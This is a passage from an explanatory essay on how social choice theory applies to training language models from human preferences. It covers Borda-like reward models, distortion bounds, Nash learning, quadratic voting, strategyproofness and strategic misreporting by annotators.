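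The model learns these weights, even though nobody objects to helpfulness or safety, because the loss depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their direction. Since a third of the annotators disagree with the majority, the best scores for R and S are only moderately above P's, at about 0.5 and 0.9. But S is six times as helpful as R, so a model that gave 0.5 points per unit of helpfulness would give S a score of 3 and predict that 95 percent of people prefer S to P, when only 67 percent do. The only pair of weights that gives both R and S suitable scores is negative on both features.

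Those weights put P and Q in the wrong order, but the two responses are so similar that the mistake adds only about 0.005 to the loss, compared with scoring them equally. If the data contained only three responses that didn't lie on a line, two weights would be enough to produce any gaps between their scores, and the model could match the unanimous preference. The fourth response creates more gaps than the two weights can fit separately.

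Hollender and Kraiczy proved that this failure can still occur with more flexible models. Their result covers polynomials of any fixed degree, which can also use squares and products of features, and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on the size of their weights. For each class, there is a set of responses on which the best-fitting model reverses a unanimous preference. The polynomial construction needs four responses for degree 1, eight for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A more flexible model can avoid the failure on any particular example, but it will fail on a more elaborate one. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks.

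In the example, five of the six comparisons set more helpfulness against less safety, and the responses in those pairs lie over 150 times as far apart as P and Q, so these comparisons dominate the fit. But Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a linear model never reverses a unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the differences all have the same length. This holds even for responses that are not in the data, provided that at least two annotators have different priorities. The guarantee can fail if the lengths vary, and it does not prevent the model from overruling a majority.

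Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling the differences before calculating the loss. Covering every direction is harder and may require reweighting the data or collecting new comparisons. The theorem also assumes perfectly even coverage, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would get close enough to it.

Ge and colleagues change the voting rule instead. Their rule first excludes every ranking that reverses a unanimous preference. From the remaining rankings that a linear model can produce, it puts first the response with the highest Copeland score that can go there, then fills each later place the same way. The result matches the majority ranking whenever one exists and a linear model can produce it. The first step is necessary because, as they also proved, any linear rule based only on majority verdicts must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. To use the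 rule, developers would have to estimate the majority's preference for every pair of responses, which takes much more data than they usually collect.

Large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the theorem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, where such principles guide the comparisons. If one response is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, a reward model that prefers the second fails the developers' own standard.

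### How training magnifies small gaps

A small error in the scores can become a large one when developers train the language model to score well. The penalty for differing from the original model limits this effect. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the best policy under that penalty:

new probability of *y* ∝ original probability of *y* × *e*^(*β* × *r*(*y*))

Here *β* is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the original model produces A, B and C equally often, and the reward model assigns them the scores from the five-voter example.

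| Response | Original model | *β* = 1 | *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 38% | 5% |
| B | 33% | 51% | 95% |
| C | 33% | 11% | 0% |

If B's reward exceeds A's by 0.31, B is about a third more likely than A when *β* is 1 and 21 times as likely when *β* is 10. When *β* is 10, the penalty is weaker and the model hardly ever gives A, the answer that a majority prefers. The original model's probabilities also matter less as the penalty weakens. Even if the original model had produced A nine times as often as B, B would still get 70 percent of the probability the two share when *β* is 10.

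Some errors grow less than this. The gap between P and Q is only 0.01, so *β* would have to be about 100 to make P three times as likely as Q. The danger is more serious when the public is divided, because a modest difference in average support can nearly eliminate an answer that many people want.

### From the theorems to deployed models

Real training violates most of the assumptions behind these results. The Borda theorem requires complete data, which developers never have, and it requires that every response be compared with the same mix of other responses. If developers compare some responses mainly with weak ones, the fitted scores adjust for that weakness, and the ranking may not match average support.

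The direct evidence that trained models behave like Borda's rule is limited. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model on artificial preferences and found that its scores closely followed average support and departed from average utility, but the options were only numbers between 0 and 1. The results of their jailbreak test, which used real labels, fit the theory but don't rule out other explanations, such as a reward model that is bad at recognising harm.

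The choice of voting rule matters only when people disagree in particular ways. Where annotators largely agree, any sensible rule produces much the same ranking. Xing's analysis of votes on Chatbot Arena found that a single set of scores lost very little information about which models people preferred. This may explain much of RLHF's practical success, since many requests have answers that most people would recognise as good. The theorems are more relevant to prompts about politics, religion or personal advice, and an average over all topics would hide a failure on those prompts.

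The list of candidates also changes during training, unlike in an election. Annotators usually compare responses from the model that developers are training, so a response's Borda score depends on which other responses that model tends to produce. In the five-voter example, B beats A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses. Training with *β* = 1 reduces C's share to 11 percent. If the developers then collected new comparisons from the trained model and fitted the scores again, A would overtake B even if every annotator's preferences stayed the same.

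These difficulties remain even without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but it still assumes that one underlying score explains them. Dong and colleagues show that it faces the same trade-off as a reward model between hiding differences among responses and exposing cycles that no scores can fit.

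Developers could measure how often their own reward model gives the higher score to the response that only a minority of annotators preferred, by collecting several labels for each pair of responses on a sample of contested prompts. With only one label per pair, they can't tell whether a reward model that disagrees with the label is disagreeing with most annotators or only with an unusual one.

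## Whether comparisons reveal how strongly people care

Utilitarians need to know how much each person gains from an option, while defenders of voting only need to know which option each person prefers. A paired comparison records which option a person prefers, as a vote does, but under the Bradley–Terry model it also carries some information about intensity, because people choose more consistently when they care more. If people choose this way, a developer with enough comparisons might hope to find the response with the highest total utility without asking anyone to put a number on how much they care.

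### Equal win rates, unequal totals

This hope fails if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose people compare responses Y and Z.

| | Share of people | Preference | Chance of choosing Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | One third | Y, by 2.94 units | 95% |
| Second group | Two thirds | Z, by 0.97 units | 27% |
| Everyone | All | Y, by 0.33 units on average | 50% |

Each response wins half the comparisons, but Y has the higher total utility. For every three people, if Y is chosen over Z, one person gains 2.94 and the other two lose a total of 1.94. The comparisons would still split evenly if the groups' preferences were reversed, which would give Z the higher total, or if nobody cared either way. Asking more people would not help distinguish these three populations.

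The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. A utility gap of one unit raises the chance of choosing the preferred response from 50 to 73 percent, but widening the gap from two units to three raises it only from 88 to 95 percent. Strong preferences therefore count for more than weak ones, but not in proportion. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem arises whenever the relationship between utility gaps and choice probabilities isn't linear.

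Win rates fall between counting votes and adding utilities. If every gap in the example were ten times as large, people would almost always choose their favourite, and Z would win by 67 percent to 33, as in an election. If every gap were a tenth as large, the curve would be nearly straight over the whole range, and Y would win with 50.8 percent.

### How much utility a rule can lose

Even if no rule can always find the best option, we can measure how bad a rule's choice could be. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule delivers. A rule with a distortion of 1 always delivers the best achievable average, while a rule with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half of it.

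Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated the distortion of several ways to train a language model. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

1/(1 + *e*^(−*c* × (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))))

Here *c* measures how consistently people choose, and it is the same for everyone. If *c* is 4.6, people pick an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99 percent of cases.

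They proved that when each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(*c*/2) × (1 + *e*^(−*c*))/(1 − *e*^(−*c*))

The proof uses an example with one good option among many mediocre ones. Suppose that *c* = 4.6, and that 19 percent of people value option A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81 percent value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The small group's strong preference for A balances the large group's weak preference against it, so A wins half its comparisons. The other options tie with one another because everyone values them equally. A rule given only these 50–50 splits can do no better than guess which option is A. A has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, so when there are many options, guessing lowers the expected utility by a factor of about 2.3.

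Distortion depends heavily on how consistent people are.

| Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | *c* | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

More consistent choices make the problem worse, because they show more clearly which option a person prefers but less clearly how strongly. If people always chose the option they preferred, Borda's rule would have unbounded distortion.

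RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model picks the Borda winner, so the last column applies to it. Gölz and colleagues also proved that, when *c* is large, the distortion of this form of RLHF is at least about *c*, twice the optimum. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with *c*. The following example, again with *c* = 4.6, shows how this happens.

| | 95% of people | 5% of people | Average utility |
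|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

C is the best response, but suppose the starting model almost never produces it and the penalty keeps it rare, so the practical choice is between A and B. About 70 percent of people would pick A over B in a direct comparison. But if nearly all the data compare A or B with C, the reward model gives B the higher score, because B wins 5.9 percent of its comparisons with C, thanks to a few people who strongly favor it, while A wins 5.1 percent. Training then moves the model towards B, even though B's average utility is less than a quarter of A's.

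This failure occurs only when annotators see a mix of responses very different from what the starting model produces. Developers who collect comparisons of their own model's responses avoid most of that mismatch, and Gölz and colleagues don't establish how bad RLHF can be in that case. The result is more worrying for developers who reuse other people's data, such as UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset that contains responses from seventeen models.

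### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues published in 2024, has the lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee from one comparison per person. It applies the idea of a maximal lottery to whole language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the method, which has two stages:

1. Developers fit a preference model that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the chance that a person prefers the first. It gives no response a score of its own, so it can represent a Condorcet cycle.
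2. Developers then look for the equilibrium of a game between two policies, where a policy is a model's set of probabilities for producing each response. Each policy answers the same prompt, and its payoff is the predicted chance that people prefer its answer. Both pay a penalty for departing from the starting model.

At the equilibrium, neither policy can gain by changing. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy that stays equally close to the starting model. Developers approximate this equilibrium through self-play, training a model against versions of itself.

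The proof that the method is optimal takes two steps. The Nash policy at least ties with every permitted policy, so it at least ties with the one that has the highest average utility. The second step turns this tie into a statement about utility. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is 1/4 for each unit of *c* times the utility gap. Let *s* be its average slope from the middle to the largest possible gap. For any two responses with utilities *u* and *v*,

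chance of choosing the first − 1/2 ≤ *c* × (*u*/4 − *s* × *v*)

When the Nash policy is compared with the best policy, the left-hand side, averaged over people and responses, is at least zero. So a quarter of the Nash policy's average utility is at least *s* times the best policy's, and the distortion is at most 1/(4*s*). When *c* is 4.6, *s* is 0.107 and this upper bound is 2.34, which matches the lower bound. The proof for Borda's rule uses the inequality twice, so its upper bound is the square of this one.

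The guarantee holds for any mix of comparisons and any strength of penalty, which is an advantage over RLHF. But it concerns the worst case, and RLHF can do better in others. In the earlier election where three voters rank the options ABC and two rank them BCA, suppose the three value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the two value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. B's average utility is 0.94 and A's is 0.6. If people nearly always choose the option they value more, Nash learning picks A because a majority prefers it, and RLHF picks B. Average utility can also be high when a minority is badly served, which is why Brodkey and colleagues extended the guarantee to separate groups.

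### Making Nash learning practical

According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, the original experiments produced a model whose summaries beat an RLHF model's 59.8 percent of the time. Since then, researchers have mostly tried to make the method more efficient and reliable.

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a simplified version called Direct Nash Optimization. In each round, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a stronger "teacher" model adds one, and an AI annotator rates them all. Developers keep only pairs with clearly different ratings, train the model to favour the better response in each pair, and start the next round with the updated model. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7 to 45.3 percent, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8 to 18.4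 percent.

These gains provide little evidence about how to combine people's preferences. GPT-4o was the teacher, the annotator and the judge, and AI judges tend to favour models trained on their own output. The results also come from single runs. Removing the teacher's responses lowered performance by several points, which suggests that some of the gain came from learning from a stronger model. Rating each response separately also reintroduces a single score, so the comparisons for any one prompt can't form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues state that the theory's guarantees don't carry over to the practical version.

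An approach that takes less computation leaves the model unchanged and applies the game when someone asks a question. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, sampled 64 responses to each prompt, had a preference model compare every pair, and calculated the equilibrium among them. This raised the win rate against reference answers from 63 to 74 percent on a summarisation dataset, from 44 to 69 percent on a dataset about helpfulness, and from 24 to 49 percent on UltraFeedback. The method needs 2,016 comparisons per prompt and can't find a good response that the original model would almost never write.

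Both approaches rely on estimates of what people prefer, and a narrow majority in the data may not exist in the population. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an adversary that can alter the estimated preferences within a fixed limit. Suppose A beats B by 52 percent to 48, B beats C by 80 to 20, and C beats A by 80 to 20. The adversary needs only a small change to reverse the first result but much larger ones to reverse the other two, so the policy has to do well whether A or B wins the first comparison.

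On 60 artificial problems of this kind, the robust policy had a better worst case than standard Nash learning whenever the adversary's budget was at least as large as in training. Policies trained with the bigger budgets did worse than the standard method when the actual changes were small. In a test on summaries, AI judges that had played no part in training preferred the robust model 58 to 73 percent of the time in five of six comparisons, and the sixth was a tie. Ahmed and colleagues say that none of their experiments verifies the theoretical guarantee. They also report that only 1.4 percent of the sets of three responses they checked contained a cycle, so the ability to represent cycles may matter little for tasks like this one.

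Other work studies how to find the equilibrium. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, identify exploration as a main obstacle, because a model that rarely tries new responses learns little about them. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that one standard algorithm reaches the equilibrium quickly without any penalty, provided that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. This condition is demanding, because a maximal lottery never picks a response if everyone prefers another one to it.

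These studies show that developers can run versions of Nash learning on real language models. But the studies used AI judges or artificial preferences, so they don't show that Nash learning gives people more total utility than RLHF does.

### Asking for more than one comparison

The lower bound on distortion comes from having too little information about each person, so the obvious remedy is to ask each person for more. Halpern and colleagues describe results by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues in which two comparisons per person are enough. Besides some milder conditions, both groups assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as its length or politeness. The two comparisons then reveal how those weights vary across the population.

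This is enough to maximise total utility or to follow a rule that favours equality, such as the Nash product. A single comparison isn't enough for a rule that favours equality either. In the earlier choice between 2 for everyone and 3 for half but 1 for the rest, people split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses can have a similar benefit. According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found that these choices could identify people's preferences almost completely, again under assumptions about how those preferences are structured.

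Without such assumptions, two answers from each person may not be enough to show which response has the higher total. Suppose everyone in the first example compares Y and Z twice, and the second answer doesn't depend on the first. About 35 percent choose Y both times and 35 percent choose Z both times, so the responses are still tied. The people who care most are the most likely to repeat their choice, so a third answer breaks the tie, with 30 percent choosing Y all three times and only 25 percent choosing Z all three times.

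Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many answers a developer needs in general to rank AI models by average utility. The simplest method estimates each person's utility gap from their answers and averages the estimates. It is biased because someone with the largest possible gap can seem to care less than they do but never more. Averaging over more people doesn't remove this bias. If the difference in average utility between two AI models is ten times smaller, this method needs at least about a hundred times as many answers from each person.

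Aiyer and Shao's better methods correct the bias. They need only a fixed number of extra answers per person each time the difference becomes ten times smaller, and Aiyer and Shao proved that no method can improve on this rate. One version chooses at random how many answers to use from each person. In simulations, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 answers per person, although a few people had to give many more.

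These numbers are encouraging, but the method requires each repeated answer to be independent. Someone asked to compare the same two responses five times will probably remember and repeat their first answer, which would make a weak preference look strong. Existing data also rarely include repeated answers. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user.

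Response times are easier to collect. People often decide quickly when one option is much better for them and slowly when the options are close, so response times may indicate how strongly people prefer what they chose, which the choice alone doesn't show. The signal is rough because people also take longer over long or difficult texts, and some people read faster than others.

Once developers have good estimates of each person's utilities, they can easily add them up. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that if utilities are weighted sums of known features, a model that follows the average of everyone's weights maximises total welfare. But people who know this have a reason to exaggerate how strongly they care. Developers can remove that reason by counting only which option each person prefers in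 each decision, but this discards the information about how strongly people care.

### Whether noise measures strength of feeling

The bounds of Gölz and colleagues and the method of Aiyer and Shao both treat inconsistency as a sign of weak preference. Their most important assumption is that the constant *c*, which links inconsistency to strength of preference, is the same for everyone.

Suppose Ann and Bob compare A and B many times.

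| | True preference | *c* | Typical choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A, by 0.2 | 10 | A, 88% of the time |
| Bob | B, by 0.5 | 2 | B, 73% of the time |

Bob cares two and a half times as much as Ann but chooses less carefully, so a method that assumes the same *c* for both wrongly concludes that Ann cares twice as much as Bob. More comparisons can't correct the mistake, because choice probabilities depend only on *c* multiplied by the utility gap. Doubling someone's *c* and halving their utilities would leave them all unchanged.

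Assuming a common *c* therefore means making an interpersonal comparison of the kind Arrow refused to make. In the logistic model, this comparison is easy to mistake for a statistical detail. A developer could instead rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, but that also assumes a way to compare people.

Some evidence suggests that inconsistency and weak preference go together, such as the near-random answers to political questions that Converse found. But inferring weak preference from inconsistency is much less safe, because people can also waver when a question is hard. Someone comparing two pieces of medical advice may have a great deal at stake and be unable to tell which is correct, while a spelling mistake is easy to spot even when it hardly matters. A method that uses consistency to measure intensity would give the spelling mistake more weight than the medical advice.

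The assumption is more reasonable for matters of taste, where people know what they like and the responses are easy to read. It is weakest for technical questions and for comparisons between groups that differ in expertise, reading speed or patience.

### Quadratic voting

Another way to learn how much people care is to make them give something up. In quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed, people buy votes at a rising price. The first vote on an issue costs 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5, and the *n*th 2*n* − 1, so *n* votes cost *n*² credits in total. With 100 credits, someone can cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four.

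The rising price is meant to make the number of votes people buy proportional to how strongly they care. Someone should keep buying votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to them. An extra vote is worth roughly the benefit of winning multiplied by the chance that this vote decides the result. Its price rises in proportion to the number already bought, so someone who cares three times as much should buy about three times as many. If each vote cost the same, people would have a reason to spend everything on the issue they cared about most.

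In the first example, for every person who prefers Y by 2.94, two prefer Z by 0.97. The Y supporter's preference is about three times as strong, so they buy about three votes for every one that each Z supporter buys. Y wins by about 3 to 2 and has the higher total utility, whereas an ordinary vote would choose Z by 2 to 1.

This argument doesn't depend on noisy choices, but it does depend on other strong assumptions. Everyone must have about the same idea of how likely an extra vote is to decide the result. In a large election that chance is tiny, and people may vote to express an opinion instead of calculating their vote's likely effect. Credits must also be worth the same to everyone. If people pay with money, a rich person can buy more votes than a poor person who cares just as much.

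Giving everyone the same number of artificial credits removes the advantage of wealth. Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives did this in 2019, when they used quadratic voting to decide which spending bills to prioritise. But equal budgets show only how each person divides their concern among the issues on the ballot. Someone who cares a little about everything spends as many credits as someone whose livelihood depends on one of the bills. The result also depends on which issues are on the ballot, since adding one that matters to a particular group draws that group's credits away from the others.

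Collusion is an even more serious weakness. One person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, but ten people can cast one vote each for a total of 10 credits, so a passionate voter gains by paying others to vote the same way. Someone who splits 100 credits among a hundred fake accounts gets a hundred votes instead of ten. Quadratic voting therefore needs reliable identity checks and works better in a legislature or a company than on an open website.

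## Whether people can gain by misreporting what they want

Quadratic voting is vulnerable to people who buy and sell votes. Under ordinary ranking rules, people can sometimes get a better result simply by submitting a false ranking. In the earlier election where three voters rank the options ABC and two rank them BCA, Borda's rule elects B. A's supporters can prevent this by falsely ranking B last.

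| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| A's three supporters report ACB | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
| B's two supporters also report CBA | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

The trick works even if only two of A's three supporters use it. But if B's supporters expect it, they can rank C first, since they prefer C to A. C then wins, although all five people prefer B to C.

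A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this doesn't extend to three or more options. Suppose a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings, people can submit any ranking without ties, and at least three options can win. If the rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins.

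One proof uses the rule to build a group ranking and then applies Arrow's theorem. Suppose no voter can ever gain by lying, and one voter's change of ballot changes the winner from A to B. The first ballot must rank A above B, because otherwise a voter with those preferences would gain by submitting the second ballot instead. By the same reasoning, the second ballot must rank B above A. It follows that a winner keeps winning unless some voter moves another option above it.

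It follows that an option wins if everyone ranks it first. Some set of ballots makes it win, and it still wins after being moved to the top of each ballot, because this puts no other option above it.

The group ranking of A and B comes from moving both to the top of every ballot, without changing which of the two is higher, and seeing which one wins. (A similar argument shows that one of them must.) This ranking meets Arrow's conditions:

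- Independence: reordering the options below A and B puts nothing above the winner, so the result depends only on how people rank A and B.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, A is now first on every ballot and wins.
- Transitivity: if three options are at the top of every ballot, the winner still wins when either of the others moves down. It therefore ranks above both, so the three can't form a cycle.

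Arrow's theorem implies that the group ranking has a dictator. The original rule's winner ranks first in that ranking, so it must be the dictator's favourite.

The theorem shows that under every other rule, someone can gain by lying in at least one profile. It doesn't show how hard such a lie is to carry out, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out.

### Ways out and their costs

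If preferences are single-peaked, people can report their favourite points on the line and the group can choose the median. Suppose Papa Bear wants porridge at 70 degrees, Baby at 55 and Mama at 40. The median is 55. Papa can't raise it by claiming to want 100 degrees, though that would raise the average from 55 to 65, and claiming to want less than 55 would lower the median. The rule is fair and simple, but it ignores how strongly people feel and works only when the options fall on a line. With several dimensions, a group can take the median of each, but this is strategyproof only if people judge each dimension separately. Someone who likes long answers only when they are friendly may have a reason to lie.

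Using chance can also remove the incentive to lie. Gibbard proved in 1977 that random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule among those that may use a lottery and must elect any option that everyone ranks first. It draws a voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and elects that voter's favourite. Voters can't gain by lying because a ballot matters only when the rule draws it, and then an honest ballot gets the voter their first choice. The drawback is that a compromise that everyone ranks second can never win. The theorem also implies that voters can gain by lying under maximal lotteries in some profiles.

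When a group wants to maximise total utility, payments can give people a reason to report honestly. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) method, each person pays an amount equal to the loss their report causes everyone else. In an earlier example, Ann valued X at 10, while Bob and Cem each valued Y at 4. X wins by 10 to 8, and Ann pays the 8 that the others lose. Bob could make Y win by claiming to value it at 7, but he would then pay 6 (Ann's loss of 10 minus Cem's gain of 4) for an option worth only 4 to him.

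Like quadratic voting with real money, the method favours the rich and is vulnerable to collusion. For example, if Bob and Cem both claim to value Y at 11, Y would still win if either were left out, so neither pays anything.

A group could also settle for a rule that is hard to manipulate. John Bartholdi and colleagues argued in 1989 that manipulation is a real threat only if people can easily compute which lie would work. Computational difficulty offers little protection when there are few options, since someone who knows the other ballots in a three-way race can try all six rankings. How often lying works under a rule may matter more. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) found that instant runoff was the least vulnerable of eight rules to strategic voting in simulated elections, while Borda's rule and approval voting were among the most vulnerable. But instant runoff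 can eliminate a widely acceptable compromise because few people rank it first.

### Annotators who misreport

Because reward models can follow Borda's rule, annotators may also be able to gain by misreporting. An and Du suggest using rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that always elect a Condorcet winner. This would help in the five-voter election, where A's supporters would win by being honest, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that voters can still gain by lying under these rules in other profiles.

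*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for training on diverse preferences are not strategyproof. In one example, the developer estimates each annotator's preferences and picks the response that scores highest when the estimates are added together. The first annotator cares only about detail and the second only about warmth.

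| | Detail | Warmth | Total if both are honest | Total if the first misreports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Response Q | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both annotators label honestly, P wins and each gets 0.5. The first annotator can do better by pretending in their labels to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. Q then wins, giving the first annotator 0.75 and the second 0.

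In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can destroy nearly all the value of the result by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody but happens to accompany their preferred response. In the proof, this annotator can claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined, so developers could reduce the danger by limiting each person's weight.

Strategyproof methods can also give poor results. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* annotators, any such method sometimes delivers no more than 1/*k* of the best achievable total value. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the method must have a dictator or choose between only two fixed options. Suppose the dictator values P at 1 and Q at 0.99, while everyone else values P at 0 and Q at 1. The dictator chooses P, which has a total value of 1, while Q's total is nearly *k*. With 100 annotators, the group gets about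 1 percent of the value it would have gotten from Q. This is a worst case, and the proof assumes that annotators can have any ranking of the options.

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a model can adjust each feature of its responses independently. Their method estimates how much weight each annotator gives each feature, takes the median weight, and trains the model on a cautious version of the result. An annotator can then affect only whether the model produces more or less of a feature, and the best way to get the amount they want is to report honestly. Annotators can still gain by lying when the estimates contain errors, but the upper bound on this gain halves when each annotator makes four times as many comparisons.

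They also argue that the result approaches the highest total utility as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. This requires the median weight to be close to the average, which isn't always true. If 60 percent of annotators give warmth a weight of 1 and 40 percent give it −5, the median is 1 but the average is −1.4. The method would make the model as warm as possible, even though this lowers total utility.

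Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study payments instead. They imagine groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of training a model. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. Without payments, a group can gain by overstating its size. It can usually also gain by exaggerating how much it dislikes its least favorite response, which makes the trained model less likely to produce that response.

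With a version of VCG payments, each group does best by reporting its preferences honestly. Calculating the payments exactly requires an extra training run for every group, to find out what the others would have received without it. Approximations that need less computation either weaken the guarantee of honesty or may require the developer to pay some of the groups. In tests with the language model Llama 2 7B and two simulated groups, Sun and colleagues tried two kinds of lie, and both were profitable without payments and unprofitable with them. Such payments make sense for organisations that buy a service together, but are less suitable for ordinary annotators, whom developers pay for their work.

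### Voting on one choice at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more hopeful result by assuming that a model chooses between two responses at a time. They also assume that each person's welfare is the sum of their gains and losses over all these choices, and that their utilities are weighted sums of known features.

A rule is strategyproof exactly when other people's reports alone determine which model behaviours are available to a person, and the rule always delivers that person's favourite among them. This theorem describes what all strategyproof rules have in common, but finding an explicit list of the rules remains an open problem.

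Voting by issues is one family of rules that qualifies. For each pair of responses, the rule counts only which one each person prefers, and extra support for a response never makes it less likely. A false vote on a pair can therefore only hurt the person who casts it. Random dictatorship belongs to this family. RLHF on everyone's pooled comparisons does too, if annotators always choose the response they prefer and the training comparisons match the choices the model will face.

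The Borda example doesn't contradict this, because its rule picks one winner from three options. A's supporters could rank C above B without hurting themselves because nobody had to choose between B and C. If a model did have to choose between them, the false ranking would make it more likely to give A's supporters C, which they like least. Standard RLHF is probably closer to the Borda case, since it pushes the model towards the highest-scoring of all the responses it could write.

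Random dictatorship also ignores how strongly people feel, so it can lose almost all the achievable welfare if a few people care intensely about something and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and responses from language models, where this pattern did not generally arise.

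### How often people vote strategically

Researchers can't easily measure strategic voting because they rarely know what voters really want. Germany's electoral system makes this easier because each voter casts two votes. One is for a party and largely determines its share of seats. The other is for a local candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Supporters of a candidate with no chance have a reason to abandon the candidate but usually not the party. Spenkuch (2013), in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, compared the two votes in the 2005 and 2009 elections and estimated that about 35 percent of voters abandon their favourite candidate if that candidate can't win. Without strategic voting, about one district in ten would have had a different winner, although the effects on the parties' total seats partly cancelled out.

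Insincere ballots are a much smaller share of all ballots, because most voters prefer a candidate who has a chance of winning. Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimated that 63 to 85 percent of Japanese voters were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 percent of those voted for someone other than their favourite. The distinction between honest and strategic voters is also not sharp. Spenkuch (2018), in *Expressive vs. strategic voters*, concluded that neither a purely strategic theory nor one based on expressing support explains how Germans vote.

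Borda's rule gives people more opportunities to manipulate the result, but they often don't use them. *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* (Kube and Puppe, 2008) reports an experiment in which groups of three chose among four options with cash prizes. One member could earn an extra €1.50 by lying to get their first choice instead of their second. Only 11 to 17 percent of these members lied this way when they knew the others' preferences, compared with 50 to 52 percent when they had also seen the others' votes. Many of those who hadn't seen the votes chose the safer option of ranking their second choice first. The stakes were low, but the results suggest that uncertainty about others' votes discourages manipulation.

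Strategic voting can even be useful. Lehtinen's *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (2007) found that strategic voting increased total utility in simulations of Borda's rule, even when voters had unreliable information about one another. This is probably because strategic voters take into account how much they care, which an honest ranking leaves out. The benefits may be uneven, though, since *Who votes more strategically?* (Eggers and Vivyan) found that older and richer people in Britain vote more strategically than younger and poorer ones.

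### Crowds and organised groups

These findings support the view that annotators who act alone pose little risk to developers. An annotator typically sees a small share of the comparisons and doesn't know what the others chose, and one person's labels hardly affect the final model. With 1,000 voters in the same proportions as the original five, B would lead A by 200 points under Borda's rule, but each of A's supporters who falsely ranked B last would reduce that lead by only one point.

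But some lies require no knowledge of other people's reports. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group gives every response some value but likes some more than others, it gains by exaggerating its dislike of the worst one, whatever the other groups report. Annotators who only compare pairs can exaggerate too, by choosing the same way every time, because more consistent choices imply a stronger preference under the Bradley–Terry model. For one annotator among thousands, the gain would be too small to matter much.

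Organised groups are a more serious threat. If 201 of A's 600 supporters agreed to rank B last, A would win. A company, government or campaign could give its members the same instructions, learn from opinion polls what everyone else is likely to report, and test each new version of the model to see whether the plan is working. Uncertainty discouraged many of Kube and Puppe's participants, but it would be a much smaller obstacle for such a group.

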